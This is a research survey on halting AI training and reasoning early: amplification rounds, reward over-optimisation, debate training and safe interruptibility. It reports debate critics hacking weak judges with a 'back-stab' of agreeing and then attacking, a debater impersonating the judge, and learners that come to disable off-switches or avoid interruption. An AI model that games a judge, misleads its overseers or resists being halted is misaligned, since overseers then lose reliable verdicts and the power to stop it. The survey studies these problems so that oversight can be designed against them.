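1. The overseer H answers questions with help from copies of X, and the system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model learns to predict H's decisions, so that it can stand in for H.
3. This stand-in and copies of X answer many more questions together.
4. X trains on those questions and their final answers, without seeing the subquestions.

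If we divide the process into rounds, then

quality after round k+1 = quality after round k + gain from amplification − loss in distillation.

The gain is how much better the team answers than X alone. The loss is how much worse the new X answers than the team it imitates. Quality rises in a round only if the gain is larger than the loss. Suppose quality starts at 50, the gains over four rounds are 6, 4, 2 and 1, and the loss is always 1.5. Quality then goes to 54.5, 57, 57.5 and 57, so the fourth checkpoint is worse than the third.

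| Round | Gain | Quality of the team | Quality of the new X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 56 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 58.5 | 57 |
| 3 | 2 | 59 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 58.5 | 57 |

The fourth round makes X worse, so an overseer who uses the latest checkpoint is better off if the halt comes after the third. Gains are likely to shrink like this because splitting a question stops helping once X can answer it as reliably as the team can combine the parts. The best system in the table is the round-3 team, made up of the overseer and copies of the round-2 model. An overseer who can wait longer for answers after the halt could use that team instead of any checkpoint.

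The 2018 experiments could not show whether real tasks behave this way. No human took part, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the toy problems had direct solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know. X needed 6,000 to 24,000 example decompositions per problem type, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled answers.

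X always scored below the team, as the loss term implies. Its accuracy also fell repeatedly during training, because the software made the problems larger whenever X reached 85% accuracy, and X then did worse on the largest ones until it caught up. A developer who halts just after such a step may see a lower score than before, although the model is no worse. No published study seems to have measured the gain and the loss separately over many rounds with a human overseer.

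### When the gain runs out

Some evidence comes from self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs and no human splits the questions. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which gains stalled or reversed after many rounds. Once a model has learned what it can from the data, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which the model only copies itself. In the equation above, the gain is then zero and only the loss remains.

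Training can avoid a decline, at least over a moderate number of rounds. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic data for nine generations. The model improved on every benchmark throughout, though the gains shrank. This looks like the first three rows of the table, but nine generations can't show whether a row like the fourth would follow.

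Quality can also collapse within a single run, even when the reward is accurate. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming, with a reward that depended only on whether an automatic grader accepted the program. The share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was one run, but performance also rose and fell in series of shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. Lin's explanation is that continued training narrowed the model's range of solutions and overwrote its broader coding ability. Penalties for changing the model too much did not prevent the collapse.

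Lin could see each peak and go back to it because the grader was reliable. One remedy was to start each training run from the previous run's best checkpoint and stop three steps after the point where the previous run had peaked. After ten runs, the model solved 22.2% of problems, compared with 11.8% without this rule, although the higher figure comes from only three seeds. An overseer of tasks that people cannot check has no reliable grader for finding the peaks.

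### Does every checkpoint have to be aligned?

If a training process always runs to the end, people use only the last model. If it can be halted at any point, they might use any checkpoint, so every checkpoint needs to be safe. In iterated amplification, every version of the model needs to be safe even without a halt, because each one helps to train the next.

The argument for the scheme is by induction. A trustworthy human working with trustworthy assistants forms a trustworthy team, and if distillation preserves trustworthiness, the next assistant is trustworthy too. If both steps hold, every checkpoint is safe to use, even a weak one, which would meet the fourth requirement for a useful halt during training.

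Supporters want distillation to keep each model corrigible, meaning that it tries to do what its operator wants and accepts correction. This is a fairly modest requirement, because a model can meet it without fully understanding human values. In one version of the scheme, early models could not learn those values anyway, because the human sees only small pieces of each question. A corrigible early checkpoint might misunderstand an instruction, but it would let its operator correct the mistake.

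Critics doubt that distillation preserves even this. X is trained on the overseer's decisions but not the reasons for them, so it may pick up behaviour that only looks corrigible on familiar questions. Later, more capable versions will face questions that nobody could have included in training. If X has a flaw that the overseer cannot see, every assistant in the next team will share it, so a vote among them won't remove it. The models could then drift further and further from the original human, even though each one is close to its predecessor.

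Supporters reply that a team can break an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, and can also ask it in several ways and treat conflicting answers as a warning. They argue that a wrong guess about what people want does little harm if the model treats it as provisional and avoids irreversible actions. They accept that good behaviour is hard to guarantee on questions nobody can sample yet.

Much of this dispute is about what distillation loses. The next round of amplification can make up for a small loss of skill, as in the table. But if distillation makes the model less willing to accept correction, higher quality in later rounds does not compensate and may make the problem worse.

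Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied how traits pass from one model to the next in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or a tendency to give harmful advice, then trained each generation on the outputs of the one before. When every generation started again from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. A trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials that used free-form documents for training. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in training. In one set-up, a superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but faded almost to nothing when it had learned from 26.

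Traits grew reliably when each generation continued from the previous one's weights and learned to prefer that model's outputs to those of the original. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this. A developer who restarts each round therefore has some reason to expect that a bad trait in the latest checkpoint is no stronger than in the one before. This result is less reassuring about good traits such as willingness to accept correction, which might also fade through copying. Roe and colleagues did not test that, and their loop had no amplification step.

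### Training against a fixed judge

Distillation can cause loss, and so can training on a judge's scores. The model may reach a point where the scores keep rising but the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

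"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures how far a language model has moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. With d as the square root of that divergence, the paper fits the gold reward, its stand-in for human preferences, as d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy reward model and are fitted separately for each method. The fitted reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

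| Method | Gain in gold score | Peak | Gain back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n answers | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | twice the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

The second formula can be used to estimate roughly how quality changes over a training run. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps returns to its starting quality after about 2,700 and then falls below it.

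Larger proxies had a lower β, which moved the peak further from the starting model, and more training data for the proxy also helped. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like early stopping, because it kept the model closer to the start but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. These results are of limited use to an overseer during a run, because estimating α and β for gold scores requires gold scores.

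More recent work relates the limit to something an overseer does know, the amount of feedback behind the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the judge and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit. If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 8.7, and doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7.

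In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, as the theory predicts. But Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find each peak, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model. Nobody seems to have tested whether a developer could use the formula to decide in advance when to stop a real training run.

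### Replacing the judge between rounds

Developers often collect new feedback during training and use it to build a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, this should add β × d × ln k to the final gold score and make the peak k times as far away and k times as high. They warned that this could hold only up to some number of rounds.

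In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. In the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the larger model's score, called the gold score, below zero. In later rounds the gold score stayed positive when each round restarted from the original model, but improvements shrank after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. Training each new reward model on the feedback from all earlier rounds worked best.

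Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable option. When they continued from the latest model, a model that had over-optimised early did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst cases.

If each round restarts training, a halt early in round four leaves a barely trained model, even though round three had already produced a good one. The developer should keep the round-three model ready for use until round four has finished. This is the same precaution as keeping the result of the last completed run when converting a contract algorithm into an interruptible one.

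### Adding a critic

The debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, tested a different remedy, keeping the judge fixed and adding a critic. The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge alone solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake an older one supervising it.

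The names of the protocols show who speaks before the judge votes:

- **A:** Alice writes a solution.
- **AB:** Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it.
- **ABA:** Alice also replies to Bob's criticism.

One model plays both roles and learns from both. Bob's reward is the share of the judge's votes that go against Alice. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model directly on the correct answers.

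| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (A) | 72.6% | declines |
| Judge with critic (AB) | 74.7% | stays near the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | levels off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and third rows. That is only two percentage points, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on correct answers. More importantly, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Without one, after the peak, the verdicts became steadily less related to whether the answer was right, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

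Bob often won by pointing out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, but he also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he earned more reward whenever Alice lost, and by the end he rarely conceded.

Alice's reply did not help with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, ABA, which includes Alice's reply, did better than AB, and AB did better than A. ABA with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as AB with the standard judge, even though both debaters had become more manipulative.

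The critic, Bob, could also hack the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. They also point to a concurrent experiment by Wells and others, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training, which may partly explain why the results differed.

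Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch was used to train Alice to write solutions. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run. A developer who has to halt training very early may therefore get a better model without the critic.

Early checkpoints can also be less safe than later ones. In a separate test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Alice obeyed at first, but training eventually overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. In one set-up without a critic, the researchers estimate that Alice took about a fifth of the run to learn to ignore the instruction. Halting during that period would leave a model that still misleads people when instructed to.

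### Why a plateau is worth more than a peak

A developer who had the correct answers could test every saved checkpoint and use the best one. Without those answers, the developer cannot identify a brief peak in performance, so the peak is of little use. The invented example below has two training runs with four checkpoints each.

| Run | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Average |
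|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High peak | 70% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 66% |
| Plateau | 66% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 72% |

A developer who could measure accuracy would choose the first run and use its second checkpoint. A developer who can't measure accuracy and has to use the latest checkpoint at the halt does better with the second run, unless the halt comes early. The second run's worst result is 66%, compared with 50% for the first.

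The evidence that debate produces such a plateau comes from mathematics problems with definite answers, and the researchers checked only the final answer, not the reasoning. On questions about policy or values, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. After the first 40% of the run, further debate training improved accuracy little or not at all, and accuracy stayed below the level reached by training on correct answers. The judge's reliability may still have been declining slowly, so accuracy could fall in a longer run.

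## Do reasoning models give usable answers when interrupted?

Debaters, judges and the workers in a decomposition tree are now often reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that OpenAI's GPT-OSS needed more than six minutes on average for a programming problem. A halt can therefore come during the chain of thought, before a debater has written its turn or a judge its verdict.

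### Cutting a chain of thought

Wu and colleagues let each model finish a problem, then cut the saved reasoning at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and had the model continue from there. The problems came from school mathematics, the AIME mathematics competition and recent programming contests. The main models were the open-weight Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

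A hard stop closed the reasoning section, so the model had to answer. A request to hurry let the model keep reasoning. An update changed the problem.

After a hard stop, accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning the model had done. Magistral was a partial exception: on AIME and the programming problems, some of its stopped runs did slightly better than complete ones. When the stop came mattered most on problems of medium difficulty. A hard stop had almost no effect on AIME problems that needed little reasoning, and the models often failed anyway on those that needed the most.

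Asking for an answer helps a great deal compared with just cutting the model off. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each graduate-level science question, and 96% of its responses hit the limit. Ending the reasoning and prompting for an answer raised accuracy by 56 percentage points. On AIME math problems, the same step added only 9 points, presumably because the model had rarely found the answer by then.

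Further reasoning may also add little once the model has a plausible answer. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a controller stopped the model at the first intermediate answer the controller accepted. This reduced the time taken by 34%, and the number of correct answers fell only from 654 to 652 out of 768. Of the 25 wrong answers the controller accepted, 23 would have stayed wrong with more reasoning. However, the controller stopped the model only after accepting an answer, and an outside halt may come before the model has produced one.

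### Reasoning that continues in the answer

Models sometimes keep reasoning in their final answers after the reasoning section is closed, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. After early hard stops on AIME and programming problems, this sometimes made the answers ten times as long as usual. Making the model start its answer in the required format tended to shorten answers in mathematics but lowered accuracy. It had little effect in programming, because the models often continued reasoning in code comments.

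Suppose a model would normally write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 600-token answer. An overseer who stops the reasoning after 3,000 tokens expects to save 7,000. But if the answer grows tenfold to 6,000 tokens, the run takes 9,000 tokens instead of 10,600, so the halt saves only 1,600.

Leakage can also result in a response with more than one answer. Wu and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, while it was working on a question about three people's ages. It answered 12, then worked through the problem and got 24, which is correct. A program that read only the first answer would have recorded the wrong one.

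Shorter reasoning did not solve the problem. With a method that makes Qwen3-8B think in brief notes, the model's answers to programming problems were still about six times as long as usual after a hard stop at 30%.

### Panic and self-doubt

On easy problems, models that were asked to hurry did about as well as they did with full reasoning. On AIME and the programming problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%. Much of the loss came from what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B did this in about 30% of cases when the request came 30% of the way through, and in 5% when it came at 90%. The rate was 53% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, against 31% for the 20B model, so scale alone may not fix this.

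One AIME problem is to find the probability that a lottery player has won the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 draws win a prize, and only one of those wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. After being asked to hurry, it counted 115 again but wrote the result as 1/105.

Late requests could also backfire. At 90%, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without the request, because they spent tokens responding to it.

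Updates to the problem caused the largest losses, up to 60% when they came late in the reasoning. This matters for oversight because a judge may receive a rebuttal, or a worker a corrected subanswer, while still reasoning. In about 80% of the errors after an update 30% of the way through the reasoning, the model showed what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. It questioned whether the update was right and kept working on the old version of the problem, even though its instructions had warned of possible updates.

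Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, removed the loss on the two easier mathematics sets but helped less on AIME and programming. The same sentence could be dangerous in a debate if a debater could write it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, it learned to impersonate the judge, so updates need a channel that debaters cannot use.

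### Closed models

Wu and colleagues could not interrupt closed models directly, because developers do not let outsiders edit the reasoning partway through. Instead, the team turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thoughts in a visible field. All three problems appeared, but the model was much less capable in this mode, so the result is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Developers could run the direct test on their own models.

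*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) includes closed models and interrupts them by changing the request during tasks on websites. Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the change came late and it could reuse more of its work, while Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 did best when the change came early. This is some evidence that stronger models cope better with updates, but the paper does not test whether models can stop and answer.

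The main experiments also used only one interruption per problem and covered only mathematics and programming. A judge interrupted while weighing a policy argument may have no intermediate result to use.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, hid very easy questions among distractions. For example, they might tell a model that you have an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities and ask how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and longer reasoning didn't reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

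The DeepSeek comparison does not show that stopping the model earlier would have helped, because a model may write more when it is already confused, and stopping it would not remove the confusion.

Other studies force a model to continue after it tries to finish. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000. An overseer who lets models finish on their own would be less likely to see such a decline.

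Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, found a much smaller drop on AIME, from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000. They also counted how often answers changed, but those counts do not fit their accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they list 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right on 60 problems, which would lower accuracy by 30 points, but they report a rise of about one point.

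*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* tested this more directly by cutting ordinary reasoning at several points between 200 and 1,600 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 43.9% on AIME across the cuts but scored 32.0% at the end, the opposite of the usual pattern in Wu and colleagues' tests. Leakage may explain why scores were so high at the early cuts, because a model that keeps reasoning in its answer reasons for longer than its nominal budget.

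### Training for any cut-off

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a reasoning model behave like a contract algorithm. Developers usually cap the length of each attempt and give no reward if the model reaches the cap without answering. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B this way and tested it on AIME with different length limits.

| Training, with a cap of about 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with 64,000 tokens |
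|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| No reward for unfinished attempts | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Prompt for an answer at the cap and reward it if correct | 7.0% | 77.2% |

The second model learned to answer within the limit but gained little from a longer one. The third still improved with extra time but was no better than the untrained model at 8,000 tokens. These tests counted unfinished attempts as wrong, so they may understate how well the third model would do if someone stopped it and asked for an answer.

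Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models for exactly that situation. They chose several cut-offs, stopped the reasoning at each one and had the model write a short answer. The model did not know in advance where a cut would fall. Training maximised the expected value of

P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + … + Pₘrₘ,

where Pⱼ is the probability of a halt at cut-off j and rⱼ is the reward for the answer given there. The "budget-relative" part determines which stretch of reasoning gets the credit. It compares the rewards that follow a stretch with the scores at earlier cut-offs, so reasoning that comes after the model already has the right answer earns little.

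Here is an invented example with four equally likely cut-offs, where 1 means a correct answer.

| Course of the reasoning | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right only at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Right, then changes its mind | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The objective favours early answers, but it does not require that answers never get worse as reasoning continues. The third course of reasoning earns more reward than the second, even though the third ends with a wrong answer. Qi and colleagues prove that the average reward over cut-offs cannot exceed the reward for full reasoning, but their proof assumes that the model always extracts the best answer from its reasoning so far. A model that abandons correct answers does not meet this condition.

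In their main experiment, they cut off a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table shows its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average over 32 cut-offs | With 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
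| New method, reasoning rewarded equally at all four cut-offs | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Training for early halts barely reduced performance at the full budget. Only 1.1 of the 3 points gained over ordinary training came from rewarding the reasoning at earlier cut-offs. The rest came from other changes, including training the model to write answers from unfinished reasoning. The model in the third row also received that training.

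All of this training used problems with known answers. For tasks that people cannot check, a judge would have to score the answer at every cut-off, which would give the model more chances to learn judge hacking. No published study seems to have trained debaters or judges this way.

Most later work tells the model its budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents that see their total and remaining budget at every turn. The agents learned to adapt to their budget, even when it was one they had not seen in training. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, also give the model its budget, and penalize it when a right answer turns wrong. These methods suit deadlines known in advance, but not a halt without warning. They also depend on training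 the model to use its budget, since Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models without such training largely ignore a budget stated in the prompt.

### Halting a scheme built from reasoning models

When an overseer halts a decomposition tree, every worker that is still thinking has to write an answer, and it can keep reasoning inside that answer. The parent nodes then have to combine the answers. Because computation continues after the halt, the overseer should measure time and tokens until the final answer arrives. A strict cap on answer length would limit the extra computation, but it may lower accuracy in models that have not trained with one.

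Unfinished reasoning is worth saving if the model may be resumed later. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) compared continuing from a partial chain of thought with starting again on the same total number of tokens. Continuing had a higher success rate in all nine exact comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points. These were selected cases from one small model, and starting again with more tokens often closed the gap.

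Hard stops and requests to finish early need separate tests, because a judge that gives a sound verdict after a hard stop may still abandon its reasoning and answer wrongly when told to hurry. An overseer can test both at several points in the same saved reasoning and record each answer's accuracy and length. A plan to ask first and impose a hard stop at the deadline needs its own test, since a model that rushes to a wrong answer will have given it before the deadline.

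## Does the prospect of being halted change how a system behaves?

A system that has learned when halts come can adapt by trying to prevent them or by leaving its most important work until it expects not to be halted. Researchers have mostly studied attempts to prevent halts, but recent debate training has produced a clear case of work left until the end.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. A learner in this position might also learn to disable the off button. In other cases, a learner may instead seek interruptions that spare it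 a loss. The paper mentions a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an interruption as having three parts: a signal, a substitute policy that the agent follows while interrupted (such as standing still), and a probability θ that the signal takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, for any signal and any substitute policy, θ can rise towards 1 while the learner's own policy becomes as good as the best policy in a world without interruptions. Such a learner eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so.

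θ has to start below 1 because an agent that always stops in some situation never finds out what would have happened next. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is θ = 1 − c/ln t at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 14% of stop signals at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. That is a lot for an emergency button, though the schedule is slow because it has to work even if the operator tries to interrupt at every step.

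Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already meets the definition if it keeps exploring enough. It estimates the value of each action in each situation, and after every step it moves the estimate for the last action towards

reward + γ × (value of the best action available next),

where γ discounts later rewards. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. When the person shuts the robot down in the rain, the action it actually takes is worth 0, but the best one available is still to fetch a box, which is worth 1. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning therefore values going outside at 1, while Sarsa values it at 0.5 and prefers to sort boxes. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it update on an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one forced on it.

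Whether a reinforcement learning agent tries to avoid being halted depends heavily on its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some common algorithms ignore interruptions completely, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid interruptions that reduce their reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a version of Sarsa that learns from the actions forced on it tries to disable its off-switch.

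Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of every action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, so their proofs do not cover the debaters in recent experiments.

### Learning from someone else's interruptions

A debate has at least two learners, and each can learn from halts imposed on the other. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when the other car is close behind. The second car therefore learns to tailgate, so Adam can't brake safely when it snows. This can happen even if each car uses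 an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own.

El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition of safe interruptibility with two conditions. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, and what they learn from a given step must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learners that observe everyone's actions can meet both conditions. Q-learners that see only their own actions cannot, because they can't distinguish a partner's forced action from a change in the world, unless they receive a signal after each step showing whether any agent was interrupted and discard the interrupted steps.

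The equivalent in debate training would be to discard every halted debate. But the proof assumes that, given the situation and the actions, interruptions do not depend on what happens next. An overseer who halts debates because they have become alarming breaks this assumption. Discarding those debates would remove the examples most needed to discourage the behaviour.

### What the agent leaves behind

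None of these results shows whether an interrupted agent's unfinished work is useful. A safely interruptible robot acts as if it will never be interrupted, so it has no reason to keep boxes out of the doorway in case it is stopped midway.

Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions to future work. If a robot is switched off every night at 2 a.m., it should not resist, but it should also prepare its tasks so that the interruption does little harm to them. They think achieving both may need "a completely different solution".

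*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with these controls. Whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. This would help with cleanup after a halt, but it would not make an unfinished debate more informative.

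### A critic that waits for its last turn

For their 2026 report, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues trained models in debates whose end point was known in advance. The debates were about the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The proposer and the critic both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. In the four-turn version, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic responded, the proposer replied, and the critic took the last turn. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was correct.

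The critic learned to say at first that the proposal appeared correct, then to attack it as "INCORRECT" in the final turn, which Wells and colleagues call the back-stab strategy. The weak judge seemed unable to resist the emotive language. After the first 50 training steps, its verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The same trend appeared with the Qwen model as the judge, but it was slower and less extreme.

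The proposals still became more accurate throughout training. A proposer can keep learning from a harsh judge as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but the proposer still does better by solving the problem.

These results are preliminary. The plots show a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also think that limiting the debaters to 768 tokens of reasoning artificially weakened the model.

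The back-stab may not matter if the developer only wants a better proposer. Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first answer after training, and they accept that Bob may lie, comparing him to a highly motivated defence attorney. The back-stab matters much more if someone halts a debate and has to rely on the transcript.

If the debate is halted after the second or third turn, the transcript contains a solution and a critic's statement that it appears correct, which a judge could easily mistake for an independent check. If the critic opens this way whether the solution is right or wrong, its agreement is not evidence of correctness, and the judge would do better to read the solution alone. The judge rejects too many correct solutions after a full debate, but would probably accept too many wrong ones if the debate stopped before the last turn. This is an inference from the critic's strategy,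 since no published experiment seems to have collected verdicts at those earlier points.

The advice to stop after the first critique rests mainly on debates run by Elasky and colleagues, in which the critics had not been trained to win. The advice may not hold for a critic trained with a guaranteed last turn, because that critic may put its least useful statement first.

Debaters as well as critics can resort to such tactics. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and gave the debater Alice the last word, Alice began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the other debater.

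### Halting at random

The critic can afford to agree at first because it knows that it will get another turn. Developers could remove that certainty by training on debates that may stop after any turn, with the verdict taken on whatever the judge has heard. If the chance of a halt after each turn is h, the judge hears turn k with probability

(1 − h)^(k−1).

If the chance of halting after each turn, h, is 20%, the judge hears the second turn 80% of the time, the fourth 51% and the sixth 33%. Later turns therefore count for less, much as a discount rate makes later payments worth less.

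Here is an invented example. A critic that agrees and then attacks wins 20% of debates that halt early and 90% of those that reach the last turn. A critic that makes its criticism from the start wins 60% either way. If q is the total chance of an early halt, the first strategy wins

0.2q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.7q.

| Chance of an early halt | Agree, then attack | Steady criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% |
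| 20% | 76% | 60% |
| 43% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 48% | 60% |

The trick stops being worthwhile once q, the total chance of a halt before the last turn, exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If the debate can be halted after the second or third turn, with the same chance at each point, that chance must be above about 24%. In a longer debate with five possible halting points before the last turn, it need only be above about 11%.

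In general, waiting is worse for the critic only if the chance of a halt, q, exceeds G/(G + L), where G is what the critic gains by waiting if the debate finishes and L is what it loses by waiting if the debate halts. This threshold is higher when the critic loses little by agreeing early. It rises to 75% if the judge is sceptical enough that an agreeing critic still wins half of the halted debates.

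Halts should occur at random, regardless of what the debaters say, so that a debater can gain by preparing for a halt but not by trying to cause or prevent one. This combines the preparation Orseau and Armstrong wanted for scheduled interruptions with some of the protection that safe interruptibility is meant to give.

Developers could avoid discarding the rest of each debate by running it to the end, asking the judge for a verdict after every turn, and weighting each verdict by the probability of a halt there. This gives the same average reward as real halts, provided the debaters do not see the interim verdicts, but it requires more judging. Qi and colleagues did something similar when they rewarded reasoning models at several cut-offs.

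### What random halting could spoil

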